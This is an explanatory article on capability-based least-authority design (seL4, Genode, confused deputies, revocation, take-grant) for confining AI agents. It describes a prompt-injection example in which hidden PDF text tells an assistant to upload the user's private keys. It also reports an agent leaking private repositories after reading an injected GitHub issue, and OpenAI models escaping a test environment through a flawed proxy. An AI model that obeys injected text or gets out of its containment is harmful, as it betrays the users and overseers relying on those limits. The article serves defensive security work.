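# Least-authority capability design for AI components: what seL4 and Genode can enforce, and what the proofs guarantee

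## What a language-model program can reach on an ordinary computer

Least-authority design is an approach to computer security that gives each program only the access its job needs. One way to build it is a capability system, in which a program can act on a file, a device or another program only if it holds a capability, which is an unforgeable reference to that thing. Whoever gives a program a capability can later narrow it or take it back. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described this model in 1966, and two current systems, seL4 and Genode, use it. seL4 is an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines with machine-checked proofs of its behaviour. Genode is a framework for building a whole operating system out of separate parts.

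seL4 and Genode are older than programs in which a language model picks the actions, but these programs give people a new reason to want them. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, put teams of such programs on seL4 because text in the emails and web pages they read can steer them, and they hold real rights over their users' accounts. The extent of those rights depends on how ordinary operating systems grant access, under rules that mostly date from long before language models.

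### The agent loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a file. An ordinary program around it, usually called the harness, performs such actions by running a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding assistant Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. A tool is a program or function that acts on files, networks, devices or accounts, and the list gives each tool's name, purpose and parameters. The reply is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running the command `ls` and reporting the output. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. According to Bolin, one request from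 the user could lead to hundreds of tool calls.

A model's request for a tool is just text. In an example on programmer Simon Willison's blog, the model's reply contains a line naming a weather function and a city. The harness extracts that line, probably with a simple pattern match, and runs the function. Willison writes that most coding agents have a dozen or more tools, the most powerful of which execute code. A tool that runs shell commands lets the model use nearly every program on the machine.

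UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides from 2026, divides a coding agent's work into three layers. The model chooses the next step, the harness checks policy and routes the call, and an operating-system process carries it out with "ordinary permissions". In the slides' example, the agent responds to one short request to fix a bug and run the relevant checks by starting six processes, including a text search, two test runs and a style checker. Nothing on the disk changes until the harness runs a tool. So an AI component, meaning a program whose actions a language model chooses, can reach whatever the harness and every process it starts can reach.

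### How the user's identity becomes the program's reach

A process is a running program. The kernel is the part of the operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, with direct access to all hardware. Everything else runs in user mode and reaches the hardware only as the kernel permits (Heiser, 2025, *The seL4 Microkernel*). To open a file, a process makes a system call. It puts the details of the request where the kernel will read them, then executes an instruction that switches the processor into privileged mode at a fixed entry point. The kernel checks the request, then performs it or returns an error.

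On Linux and macOS, the basic file check compares a process's user and group IDs with the file's owner, group and permission bits, which state what the owner, the group and everyone else may do with the file. The check ignores the program's purpose. As Heiser points out, all processes with the same user ID and group have the same rights over all files with the same settings. A new process normally inherits the identity of the process that started it, so the six processes in the Austin example have the rights of the student at the keyboard.

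*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls rights of this kind *ambient authority*, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world of doors that have no keys and open by themselves for anyone allowed through. Its example is `open()`, the Unix call for opening a file. The caller gives a file name but no credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on who is running the program. Web cookies work similarly, according to the MIT course notes *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms*, because a browser attaches them to a request for a site without anyone choosing to use them.

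Operating systems give each program all of its user's rights partly because somebody has to keep the list of who may use each file current. Miller and colleagues explain that designers made the account the unit of access because accounts rarely change, while processes come and go constantly. Command-line conventions also encourage this design. *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper by Miller and Shapiro, compares two commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the `cp` program receives two strings and has to open the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might have named. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`, which needs no other file access but still runs with all of the user's rights.

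Miller and Shapiro also discuss the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save one file. On every widely used operating system of the time, it could also search the user's email and sell what it found without breaking any of the system's rules. People accepted this because a card game's developer decides what it does before anyone installs it, and most developers are honest. Those reasons are much less reassuring for an AI component, whose behaviour depends on text that arrives while it runs.

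### One folder and one report

Suppose a user asks an assistant on a laptop to summarise the PDFs in one folder and write the result to one report file. The assistant is a standard agent, started from a terminal under the user's own account, with a tool for running shell commands and no further limits.

| | What the job needs | What the account allows |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The PDFs in one folder | Every file the user can open, including other documents, browser data and private keys |
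| Writing | One report file | Any file the user can change or delete, including scripts that run at the next login |
| Programs | Something that extracts text from a PDF | Any installed program, and any that the assistant downloads or writes |
| Network | A connection to the model | Any address the laptop can reach |
| Online accounts | Access to the model service | Any service whose key, token or login session sits in a file the user can read |

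The assistant still cannot read another user's private files or replace the kernel unless the account it runs under can obtain administrator rights. macOS also asks the user for consent before an application first opens the Documents, Desktop or Downloads folder. But when a program starts from a terminal window, macOS usually assigns the consent to the terminal, so an earlier approval also covers programs the user runs there later.

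The table slightly understates what the assistant can reach, because it mostly covers what the assistant may do directly. Miller and Shapiro call that *permission* and use *authority* for everything a program can cause, including through other programs. An assistant that adds a command to a login script causes the user's next session to run it, perhaps long after the assistant has finished the summary.

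Products differ in their default settings, but the user account's permissions still limit what a program can reach. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff that Anthropic's coding assistant comes with no file restrictions configured, so an approved action can reach protected university data or authentication keys. In the mode where a person approves each step, the assistant asks before its file tools leave the starting folder. Anthropic describes this boundary as a permission prompt, and a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the account can. Anthropic also provides an operating-system sandbox, which is off by default.

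Online credentials create the same problem beyond the laptop. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that one common type of GitHub access token gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of them with write access, in every repository the user can access.

### Least privilege

All this violates the principle of least privilege, whose standard source is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that programs and users should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The page, which Levchenko (2017) reprints for computer security students in *Principles*, gives practical reasons. Fewer privileges limit the damage from an accident or error, and if a privilege is misused, an investigator has to examine only the programs that held it. Miller and Shapiro prefer the term least *authority*,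 because a program with few permissions can still do a great deal through other programs that have more.

Hardly anyone disputes the principle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) restates it for agents, advising developers to tie permissions to the current task and avoid excessive access to the host machine. Whether it is practical for agents is less settled. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent is valuable because it can do many different things, which tempts developers to grant it a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) is more optimistic. Organisations gave people rights by role because nobody could work out a new set for each task, but an agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and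 compute the rights needed. The folder-and-report job is an easy case because the request already names the folder and the file, while a request like "Sort out my taxes" would be hard because it names neither.

### A fooled model and a hostile component

One of the PDFs in the folder comes from a stranger's website. It contains a sentence, in white letters on a white page, telling any AI assistant to find the user's private keys and upload them to a certain address. The user never sees the sentence, but the tool that extracts the text picks it up and the harness appends it to the prompt, so the model receives the stranger's instruction along with the user's request. In this attack, called *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in data that a model reads, and the model follows them. Harnesses label parts of the prompt with roles that indicate how much weight each should have,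 but these labels only influence the model's output and cannot guarantee it. Anthropic lists several defences in its documentation and says that no system is completely immune.

Alhindi describes a real case in which an agent was reading the public issues of a GitHub repository, where anyone can post. One issue contained an instruction to copy data from private repositories into a public page. The agent followed it, and could do so because its token gave it access to every repository the user had. Security researchers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its own rights.

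In that attack, the attacker supplied only text. Alhindi's threat model also includes an attacker who can run any code inside the component and decide everything the model appears to output. A malicious plugin would give an attacker this control. A malformed PDF might do the same by exploiting a bug in the program that extracts its text, without involving the model.

Text alone can produce a *fooled model*, which acts through the harness, so a harness rule against opening files outside the folder can stop it. Arbitrary code can produce a *hostile component*, which can ignore the harness and make system calls directly. The rule can't stop this because it runs in a process that the attacker controls. In practice the difference is often small. If the harness offers a tool that runs shell commands, a fooled model can write and run a program, and the folder rule has no effect unless it also restricts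 that program.

A model might also act badly with no attacker present, because of a flaw in its training or because it pursues an aim its developers did not intend. The limits on such a model should be the same as those for a hostile component. Nobody can list in advance everything it would try, so it is safest to assume that it will make every call available to it. A barrier that withstands arbitrary code will also withstand those calls. Alhindi therefore trusts neither the model nor any other code running in the same component.

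### Limits outside the model

An instruction in the prompt to stay inside the folder makes some outputs less likely, but the kernel can enforce the limit. If the model requests a private key, whether because of a hidden sentence, a misunderstanding or a plan of its own, the request becomes a system call, and the kernel returns an error if the process has no right to the file. This check doesn't depend on how the model reasons, so it should also work for more able models, but it blocks only what the process has no right to do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says that with a sandbox even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated", which is too strong, because the assistant must still be able to write the report and a hidden instruction can make the report false.

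The limit also holds only if all the code and hardware it depends on, called the *trusted computing base*, work correctly. On Linux this includes the whole kernel, which Heiser puts at around 20 million lines with, by his estimate, tens of thousands of bugs. An attacker who can use one of those bugs to run code in privileged mode faces no further barrier. A microkernel such as seL4 keeps very little code in privileged mode and runs drivers and file systems as separate user-mode programs. Heiser cites a 2018 study of known Linux compromises rated critical, which found that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of them and made another 55% less than critical. Heiser's group built seL4 and carried out the study, so it was hardly neutral, and even by its figures about one compromise in six would have stayed critical.

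Saltzer and Schroeder explained, on the page that Levchenko reprints, why the size of the code matters. Normal use does not reveal a mistake that opens an unwanted access path, because normal users do not try improper access. Finding such a mistake requires reading the code line by line, which is feasible only when the code is small and simple.

The trusted computing base usually includes more than the kernel. Alhindi reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment whose only exit was a flawed proxy, a program that fetched software packages for them. The folder-and-report assistant also needs a proxy if it is to reach its model and no other address, and that proxy must be correct too.

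## Capabilities compared with access lists

To restrict the assistant to one folder and one report, a kernel needs a record of which program may do what to which file. Ordinary systems keep that record with the file, in an access list, while capability systems keep it with the program, in a list of capabilities. The two designs differ in more than where they store the same facts, though many people have assumed otherwise. The difference matters most when an outsider can choose the file name that a program uses, as prompt injection allows.

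### What a capability contains

Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 paper describes a design for machines that run programs for many users at once. Every computation has a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry points to one object and records which actions the computation may perform on it. An entry for a segment, a block of stored words that can also serve as a file, might allow reading only, reading and writing, or execution. Other entries give access to an input or output function, or to a fixed set of starting points in another program's code.

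A program gives an entry's position in the list, and the supervisor (roughly what people now call the kernel) looks the entry up, so the program never handles the pointer itself. If the list has nothing at that position, or the entry doesn't allow the action, the supervisor suspends the process and starts a handler in the computation that set it up. Knowing a number doesn't by itself give a program access, because position 3 may hold a report in one program's list and be empty in another's. Only the supervisor can write to the lists, so a program cannot make up an entry. Butler Lampson described capabilities in 1969 as names that programs can move around but cannot alter or create at will, so a system can accept possession as evidence of the right.

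A capability is an unforgeable reference to an object together with rights to use it. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, adds that nobody can separate the reference from the rights. By contrast, a path such as `/home/ana/report.txt` only identifies a file, and the rights to it come separately, from a user ID. Most of the argument about access lists depends on this difference.

### The access matrix

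The usual way to compare the two schemes is the access matrix, which Lampson introduced in *Protection* (1971). Each row is a program, each column is a resource, and each cell shows what the program may do to the resource. Below is the matrix for the folder-and-report job if every program had only the access it needed. It includes the separate program that extracts text from the PDFs, a backup program, and a remote-login program that uses the private key.

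| | PDFs in the folder | Report file | Private key | Connection to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | read | write | none | use |
| Text extractor | read | none | none | none |
| Backup program | read | read | none | none |
| Remote-login program | none | none | read | none |

The column under "Report file" is that file's access list, which allows the assistant to write and the backup program to read. Heiser (2025) points out in *Object Capabilities* that Unix permission bits are a compressed access list. The assistant's row is its capability list, which allows it to read the PDFs, write the report and use the connection.

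A column quickly shows who can read the private key, and a row shows what the assistant can reach. Both readings use the same cells, so it seems natural to treat the schemes as equivalent and choose whichever is handier.

Miller and colleagues call this conclusion the Equivalence Myth. They argue that the matrix shows access at a single moment, and that a security system also needs rules for how the cells change and how programs refer to things.

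Access lists and capabilities also differ in how they handle naming. Under an access list, the assistant has to name the report, usually by a path, which is separate from the right to write to it. The list also has to name the assistant. A capability needs no shared set of names, because the entry that identifies the report also carries the right. Miller and colleagues argue that no access-list system can combine the reference and the right in this way, because its references run from the resource to the program, while the program needs a reference to the resource.

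Access lists also lead designers to use coarse rows, because a list of accounts is easier to keep current than a list of processes. On an actual laptop, the four rows above become one row for the user, with "read" and "write" in almost every cell. A separate account for the assistant would help, but it would represent the program rather than a single run of it, so the next job would start with the previous job's rights unless someone edited the lists in between.

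The two systems also differ in who can change access. Whoever can edit a file's access list can usually edit all of it, and so controls every program's access to that file. In a capability system, each program manages its own capabilities and can pass on only those it holds.

Miller and colleagues admit that nothing in the matrix forbids a row for each process, and that Lampson's own presentation suggested rules for changing the cells. Their points about rows and editing therefore apply to the access-list systems that people have built, rather than to access lists in principle. In a 2015 exchange on a cryptography mailing list, Jerry Leichter praised the paper by Miller and colleagues but said that it "cheats a bit", because it answers complaints about capabilities by extending the model. Peter Gutmann was harsher, comparing their approach to picking examples very carefully and proposing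 solutions that need not work in practice. These complaints have more force against the paper's claims about revocation and confinement than against the point about naming.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) compared the two approaches formally in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They defined a small programming language and gave it two sets of rules. Under the access-control rules, the system checks each write when it happens. Under the capability rules, a program cannot obtain a write reference that it isn't entitled to use. They proved that the access-control rules allow every step the capability rules allow, but not the reverse. For example, a program that only stores a reference to something it may not write will run to the end under access control but stop under capabilities.

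The other result is that capability and access-list rules both block every write by a program that lacks the right to make it. Access lists with fine enough rows would therefore be enough if the only concern were a program exceeding its own rights. The two schemes differ when a program has the right to write but someone else chooses the target.

### The compiler and the billing file

In his short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its Fortran compiler in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how customers used the language and wrote them to a file called STAT in SYSX. Customers had no right to write there, so Tymshare gave the compiler a special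 licence to write files in its home directory.

The directory also held BILL, the billing records. A customer learned the name and gave (SYSX)BILL as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

It is hard to say what the compiler should have done differently. Rejecting every file in another directory would have broken legitimate uses. Rejecting files in SYSX was not a solution either, because the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some customers might have good reason to write there. Checking only for BILL would have missed other sensitive files. Hardy concludes that the code was correct when written and became wrong when the compiler got its licence. From then on, the compiler acted with rights from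 both the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to indicate whose rights a given request relied on.

Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two sets of rights before opening a file. A request to open BILL on the customer's behalf would then fail. But some applications soon needed more than two sets, and files were not the only things that needed protecting. In Hardy's preferred fix, the compiler has its own capability to STAT for writing statistics, and each customer passes it another capability for writing the debugging output. A customer who has no capability to BILL cannot pass one, so typing the file's name does not send the debugging output there.

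Heiser calls the problem unsolvable with access lists. That is slightly too strong, because Tymshare's new call would have stopped this particular attack. However, the call relied on every program choosing correctly every time.

### The assistant as deputy

The assistant from the folder-and-report job is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose its file tool takes a path, and the white-on-white sentence in the stranger's PDF gives the path of the user's private key. The extractor returns that sentence with the rest of the text, and the model responds with a request to read the path. The harness passes the path to `open()`, and the kernel opens the file because the user ID of the process matches the owner of the key. The stranger has used the access rights of the user's account to have the key read. The kernel cannot distinguish this request from the earlier ones for the PDFs.

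The assistant is in one way harder to protect than the compiler, because a careful programmer could track which file names came from the customer, whereas a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's sentence in one prompt.

Now suppose the user starts the assistant through a small launcher. The launcher opens the PDFs for reading and the report for writing, and passes the assistant only the open handles. On Unix these are file descriptors, numbers that index a table the kernel keeps for each process, much like positions in a C-list. The file tool now takes a handle number instead of a path. The hidden sentence can still contain the path of the private key, but the assistant has no call that would turn the path into an open file. If the model supplies a guessed handle number, such as 40, the kernel finds no entry and returns an error.

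Giving a process open file descriptors limits its access only if it has also lost its ordinary right to open files by path. On a standard Linux system the process keeps the user's ambient authority as well, so a tool that runs shell commands would bypass the descriptors at once. Hardy warned that systems that add capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes lose more from the combined disadvantages than they gain. Miller and colleagues class file descriptors as nearly but not quite capabilities, partly because processes pass them through sockets, and an access list controls who may use a socket.

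The launcher should also start a separate process for each job. If one harness holds the handles for both a summary job and the user's tax return, a sentence in a PDF can get the model to request a tax file by its handle number. The kernel will allow the request because the harness holds that handle, which makes the harness a confused deputy.

Even with one process per job, the assistant can misuse the access it has. The hidden sentence can make it write a false summary, or copy a confidential passage from one PDF into a report that the user means to publish. If the assistant holds two writable handles, one for the report and one for a log that colleagues read, the sentence can influence which of them receives the text. Rajani and colleagues proved that, in general, capabilities stop many attacks in which the adversary names the target explicitly, but not all those in which the adversary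 designates it implicitly. They found restrictions on programs under which capabilities stop every confused-deputy attack, but concluded that these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. They propose tracking where each value came from, which a system can do alongside capabilities.

So the handle shrinks the set of files an attacker can choose from. In this job, that set goes from everything the user can open to a few PDFs and one report.

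### Permission and authority

The matrix also leaves out what programs can do for one another. Suppose the user gives the assistant a capability to a mail program so that it can email them the finished report. The assistant's row gains one entry, the right to send messages to that program. The assistant still has no right to open a network connection to a mail server, but whether it can get a private PDF to a stranger now depends on how the mail program behaves.

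The matrix records permissions, not authority. In Miller's example, Alice has permission to write the system's password file and Bob does not, but Bob can talk to Alice, and Alice writes whatever he asks her to. Bob therefore has authority to write the file without having permission. His authority comes from the arrangement of permissions and from Alice's behaviour, so checking only his row of the matrix would miss it.

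Nobody can in general calculate a program's eventual authority, because that would require predicting what every program involved will do. Miller's answer is to calculate a larger set that certainly contains it. Write EA for the eventual authority. The topology bound, TA, comes from the arrangement of permissions alone and assumes that every program will pass on anything it can. The behaviour bound, BA, also takes account of the known code of certain programs. Then

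EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA.

If an effect is missing from either of the larger sets, it cannot happen. In the email case, TA includes "the assistant sends a PDF to a stranger" because the mail program can reach any address. If somebody has checked that the mail program sends only to the user's own address, BA leaves that effect out, and the user can safely grant the capability. With TA alone, the user would have to refuse a harmless arrangement.

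It is natural to assume that an AI component will misuse any access it has, and to rely only on the small programs around it being correct. For example, if the mail program accepts a recipient's address from the component, it no longer limits whom the component can send mail to.

These bounds cover only effects that travel by the system's official routes, and Miller sets aside leaks through timing and other side effects. The bounds also depend on the rules for changing permissions. For some sets of rules, no procedure can always determine whether a program could ever gain a given permission, though Miller lists at least three protection systems for which researchers have shown that such a procedure exists. Miller's definitions were informal, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed precise versions in a small object-oriented language.

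### Linux capabilities, tokens and tool lists

Linux has a feature called "capabilities" that works differently. It splits the administrator's powers into a fixed set of flags, and a process may hold some of them. For example, the flag `CAP_CHOWN` lets a process change the owner of any file on the machine. The flag doesn't refer to a particular file, and the process doesn't have to select the flag when making a request, so it is a form of ambient authority. Heiser describes these flags as access lists at the level of system calls. Duffy (2015), in *Objects as Secure Capabilities*, says they improve on the usual all-or-nothing arrangement but are closer to it than to true capabilities. They do little for the folder-and-report job, because an ordinary user's programs normally run without any of the flags and can still read the private key.

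A bearer token, such as the access tokens that online services issue, is closer to a capability. It is a string of characters, too hard to guess if well chosen, that gives access to whoever presents it. Miller and colleagues call this treating capabilities like keys, because the holder can copy a key and hand it to anyone. Capabilities in systems such as seL4 can move only by routes that the kernel controls, while a token can move by any route that carries text. Miller's general point is that access to data is limited by knowledge, not permission. If a token appears in the prompt, a hidden instruction can cause the model to include it in the report, and every reader of the report then has it.

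Tokens are also often broad, and some GitHub tokens cover every repository a user can access. A harness that holds several tokens and tries each until one works recreates the confused deputy problem, because it ignores whose request each token was for. It is safer to keep the token in a separate program and give the AI component a capability to send requests to that program. The model then never sees the token, though it can still make harmful requests that the program accepts.

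The list of tools in a model's prompt can also be mistaken for a list of rights. An entry such as `read_file` names an action but no file, so permission to use the tool is permission to read whatever the tool's process can read. Removing the entry makes the model less likely to request a read, but the process keeps its rights. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) separates a tool's description, which influences the model's choice of action, from the process's right to perform that action on a given resource. This separation is especially important for agents that write their own tools while running. In Zhang's design, adding a tool, loading new instructions or starting a child process can expand what the model sees, but none of these steps can by itself expand the agent's rights over existing resources.

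Agent libOS checks each operation at the point where code accesses the resource. The process must hold a capability for that resource, and the operation must stay within the budget and any limit set for the task. The operation must also either satisfy a fixed policy or get a person's approval, but approval cannot make up for a missing capability. In Zhang's tests of the whole runtime, none of the 119 cases produced an unauthorised effect or a wrongful refusal.

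These checks run in a Python program on an ordinary operating system, and Zhang does not claim that they are a kernel-grade sandbox. They can restrict a deceived model if all its actions pass through the runtime, but stopping a hostile component requires a kernel that rejects any request made without a capability.

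## Delegation, revocation and the spread of authority

In the folder-and-report job, the launcher gave the assistant open handles to some PDFs and one report file. The user's own access to the folder would have been too strong, because it also allows deleting files. The assistant has to give some of its access to the text extractor, and the user may want all of that access back once the report exists. A capability system therefore needs a way to weaken a capability before handing it over and a way to withdraw it later. Its users also need to know where a capability could end up if every program that receives it passes it on.

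### Weaker copies

Suppose the launcher starts with a capability to read, write and delete everything in the folder. It can derive a read-only capability to the folder, and then derive from that a capability to read only `paper3.pdf`. Deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one before passing it on is called attenuation. The assistant can do the same if it holds read access to forty PDFs but the extractor needs only the one it is converting.

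If a capability covers a set of objects O with rights R, any capability derived from it covers some O′ ⊆ O with rights R′ ⊆ R. This applies at every delegation, so a program five steps down the chain can do no more with its capability than the launcher originally allowed.

Kernels usually offer only a few fixed rights, such as read and write. To limit the assistant to ten reads, the launcher can start a small program that holds the real capability and a counter. The assistant gets only a capability to send requests to this program, which passes on the first ten reads and returns an error for the eleventh. Miller and Shapiro call a program that lets only certain messages through a filtering facet, and point out that on Unix an ordinary process reading from a socket could act as one. The same method can enforce almost any limit that a programmer can express in code, but that code becomes part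 of the trusted computing base, so a bug in the counter may give the assistant unlimited reads.

A limit of ten reads also does little to keep a PDF secret, because the assistant can copy the whole text on the first read. Limits on the number of uses are more useful for actions that have a new effect each time, such as sending an email or making a payment.

Online services attenuate authority differently. *Comparing capability systems* (Karp and Miller, 2026), a mailing-list discussion, considers access tokens that are just random strings. A holder cannot weaken such a token by editing it, so the basic method is token exchange, in which the holder swaps it for a weaker one. This works only if the service offers weaker tokens. A filtering program, by contrast, can be used in any capability system.

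### Taking a capability back

Once the assistant has a capability in its own list, the launcher can't reach into that list and delete it. In the usual object-capability model, only the holder can. Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote in 2001 that delegation in such systems is "trivial" and revocation "infeasible", and Miller and colleagues found the same belief across some twenty years of research papers. David Redell had published a way round the problem in 1974, which people now call the caretaker. For the report file it works like this:

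1. The launcher creates two small linked objects, a forwarder and a switch. They share one variable, which contains the capability to the report.
2. The launcher gives the assistant a capability to the forwarder and keeps the switch.
3. To write, the assistant sends a message to the forwarder. The forwarder looks up the variable, sends the message on to the report file and returns the reply. It does not need to understand the message, so the same code works for a printer or a mail program.
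4. When the launcher wants the access back, it uses the switch, which empties the variable. Every later message to the forwarder fails.

If the assistant has passed its access to the extractor, both lose it at the same moment, because the extractor received only the forwarder. A launcher can cut off one program and not the other if it gives each its own forwarder.

The assistant still holds the forwarder, although it is now useless, so Miller and colleagues accept that the critics were right in the narrow sense that no capability has disappeared. Miller and Shapiro argue that the critics looked only at permissions. By that measure there was nothing to revoke, because the assistant never had permission to use the report, but it did have authority over the report and then lost it. They add that, as far as they know, nobody who called revocation impossible has pointed to a flaw in Redell's method.

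Jerry Leichter complained that defenders of capabilities answer objections by extending the model. This is only partly fair here, because the forwarder needs nothing beyond Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 design. It does require planning, since a launcher that has already given the assistant direct access to the report file cannot add a forwarder afterwards. The forwarder also makes auditing harder. Karger and Herbert proposed in 1984 that a security officer should be able to list everyone with access to a compromised object, but a list of permissions would omit the assistant, whose access depends on the forwarder's code. seL4 avoids both problems because its kernel records which capabilities derive from which and can delete every capability derived from a given one.

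Forwarding is also slower, because each request makes an extra hop. Karger suggested that hardware could store the final target of a chain of forwarders and skip the intermediate steps. According to Miller and colleagues, the capability systems KeyKOS and EROS both use this technique.

### Membranes

A caretaker can leak direct capabilities through its replies. Suppose the launcher puts the forwarder in front of the whole folder instead of a single file. The assistant asks for `paper3.pdf`, the folder replies with a capability to that file, and the forwarder passes the reply along, so the assistant now has a direct capability to the file. When the launcher switches off the forwarder, the assistant loses access to the folder but keeps access to `paper3.pdf`. Miller and Shapiro mention in a footnote that the simple version of the caretaker relies on the target not giving its clients direct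 access to itself.

A membrane fixes this by wrapping every capability that passes through it in a new forwarder, and one switch controls all the forwarders. The assistant receives a wrapped `paper3.pdf`, and anything it obtains through that file is wrapped too. The membrane also has to wrap capabilities going the other way. Otherwise, if the assistant gave the folder a capability for announcing new files, the folder could use it to send back an unwrapped capability. *Capability confinement by membranes* (Jaradin, Spiessens and Van Roy, 2005) proposed adding membranes to programming languages, because it can be hard to establish from the code alone that capabilities will stay where they should.

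Plain data passes through a membrane unchanged. If one of the PDFs contains an access token for an online service, the assistant gets a working token, and the switch has no effect on it.

### What revocation cannot undo

The switch does not erase what the assistant has already read. By the time the launcher uses the switch, the text of the PDFs may be in the assistant's memory, in the prompt and on the model provider's servers. The switch also does not reverse anything the assistant has done, such as overwriting the report or sending an email. A backup can restore the report, but the capability system cannot recall the email.

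Revocation can also come too late for a call already under way. If the forwarder has just passed on a request to write a large file, emptying the variable does not stop the write. The launcher could wait for open calls to finish before it treats the access as gone, but then a slow call delays the revocation. Or the file system could check the access again before writing each block, but that makes every write slower.

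A program may also hold access that came from someone else. Miller and Shapiro note that Alice can give an existing program a revocable capability and later withdraw it, but she cannot take away rights the program already had. The assistant's full set of capabilities is known only because the launcher started it with none.

A forwarder works because every request goes through one place. In some data centres, though, programs use memory on other machines over a fast network, and their requests do not pass through a kernel. *SADRA* (Rasifard, Farahani Khojasteh et al., 2026) gives the example of a genomics pipeline in which one stage lets a later task read shared memory, and the system should withdraw that access when the work is done. If the requesting machine checks its own outdated copy of the access records, it will keep approving requests after the revocation. An attacker who controls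 the machine's software can exploit this.

SADRA checks each request twice, on network cards whose records the machines' own software cannot alter. The card on the requesting machine checks that the specific process making the request holds a capability for it, and the card at the memory then checks the request against the master record. To revoke access, the memory-side card places a "fence" on the capability and from then on rejects every request that depends on it, including requests from machines that received it third-hand. This works even if those machines have not heard about the revocation. They can find out when a request fails and then clean up their records.

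The prototype took 528 nanoseconds to clean up 128 capabilities, and it did not have to finish the cleanup before refusing access. With the checks on, data moved at 89.5 gigabits per second, compared with 90 to 91 without them, and a recommendation model ran within 1.8% of its usual speed. Rasifard and colleagues proved for a formal model that once the fence is in place, every later check at the memory fails. Their claims exclude timing leaks, attacks that block service, and faults in the cards.

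The folder-and-report assistant does not have this problem with its files, because it runs on one laptop with one kernel. It could have the problem with an online service whose servers each cache recent token checks, since some of them might keep accepting a withdrawn token for a while. SADRA's solution, a final check at the resource itself against the current record, would work there too.

### The take-grant rules

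Attenuation and revocation deal with one transfer at a time. When many programs pass capabilities to one another, it is hard to see which programs might eventually hold which capabilities. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, observed that simple protection rules "may potentially interact in extremely complex ways" and that informal arguments often miss something an adversary can use. They therefore looked for an exact method, which Lipton and Snyder (1977) developed further in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* and which became known as the take-grant model.

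The model draws a system as a graph. Its nodes are subjects, such as running programs, and passive objects, such as files. An arrow from x to y carries the rights that x has over y. Besides read (r) and write (w), there are two special rights, take (t) and grant (g). Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, gives four rules, which only a subject x can apply:

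- **Take:** if x has t over y, and y has rights β over z, then x can acquire any part of β over z.
- **Grant:** if x has g over y, and x has rights β over z, then x can give y any part of β over z.
- **Create:** x can make a new node and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up any of its rights over another node.

Here is a graph with four nodes. The first three are programs, and the key is a file:

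```
extractor <--r,w-- assistant --g--> backup --r--> key
```

The assistant can exchange data with the extractor and can give capabilities to the backup program, perhaps so that it can hand over finished reports. The backup program can read the private key. It looks as if the assistant could never get that right, because the grant arrow lets it give capabilities to the backup program and not take any. Yet four steps are enough:

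1. The assistant creates an empty box and has t and g over it.
2. The assistant grants the backup program g over the box.
3. The backup program grants the box its right to read the key.
4. The assistant takes the right to read the key from the box.

The third step requires the backup program to cooperate. A well-written backup program would never do so, but in the model any subject could, so the results are worst cases, much like Miller's topology bound. A user who does not want to rely on the backup program's code can replace the grant arrow with a channel that carries only data.

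The extractor can never get the right to read the key, even if all three programs conspire. Its only connection is an arrow labelled r and w, and no rule moves a right along such an arrow. The extractor can create any number of boxes, but no other program can get access to them.

When every node along the way is a subject, the general answer is simple. A program can acquire a right if some node already has it and a path of take and grant arrows joins the two, whichever way the arrows point. Passive objects complicate this because they cannot apply rules. Bishop writes can•share(α, x, y, G₀) for the statement that x can acquire right α over y, starting from graph G₀. If x does not have the right already, the statement is true exactly when some node s has α over y and there is a sequence of subjects u₁, …, uₘ such that:

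- u₁ is x, or u₁ can reach x by following zero or more take arrows and then one grant arrow;
- uₘ is s, or uₘ can reach s by following take arrows;
- a "bridge" joins each subject to the next. A bridge is either a run of take arrows all pointing the same way, or a single grant arrow, pointing either way, with any take arrows on each side leading towards it.

A computer can check these conditions in time proportional to the size of the graph, because it only has to search for a path. Programs may create an unlimited number of new nodes while they run, but the search can ignore them. A new node starts out attached only to its creator, so it cannot join two parts of the graph that no path joined before.

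In *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone adapted the take-grant model for seL4. They dropped the take rule because the sender's capabilities authorise every transfer in seL4. They also restricted the create rule to programs that hold a capability to unused memory.

### When nobody can calculate the answer

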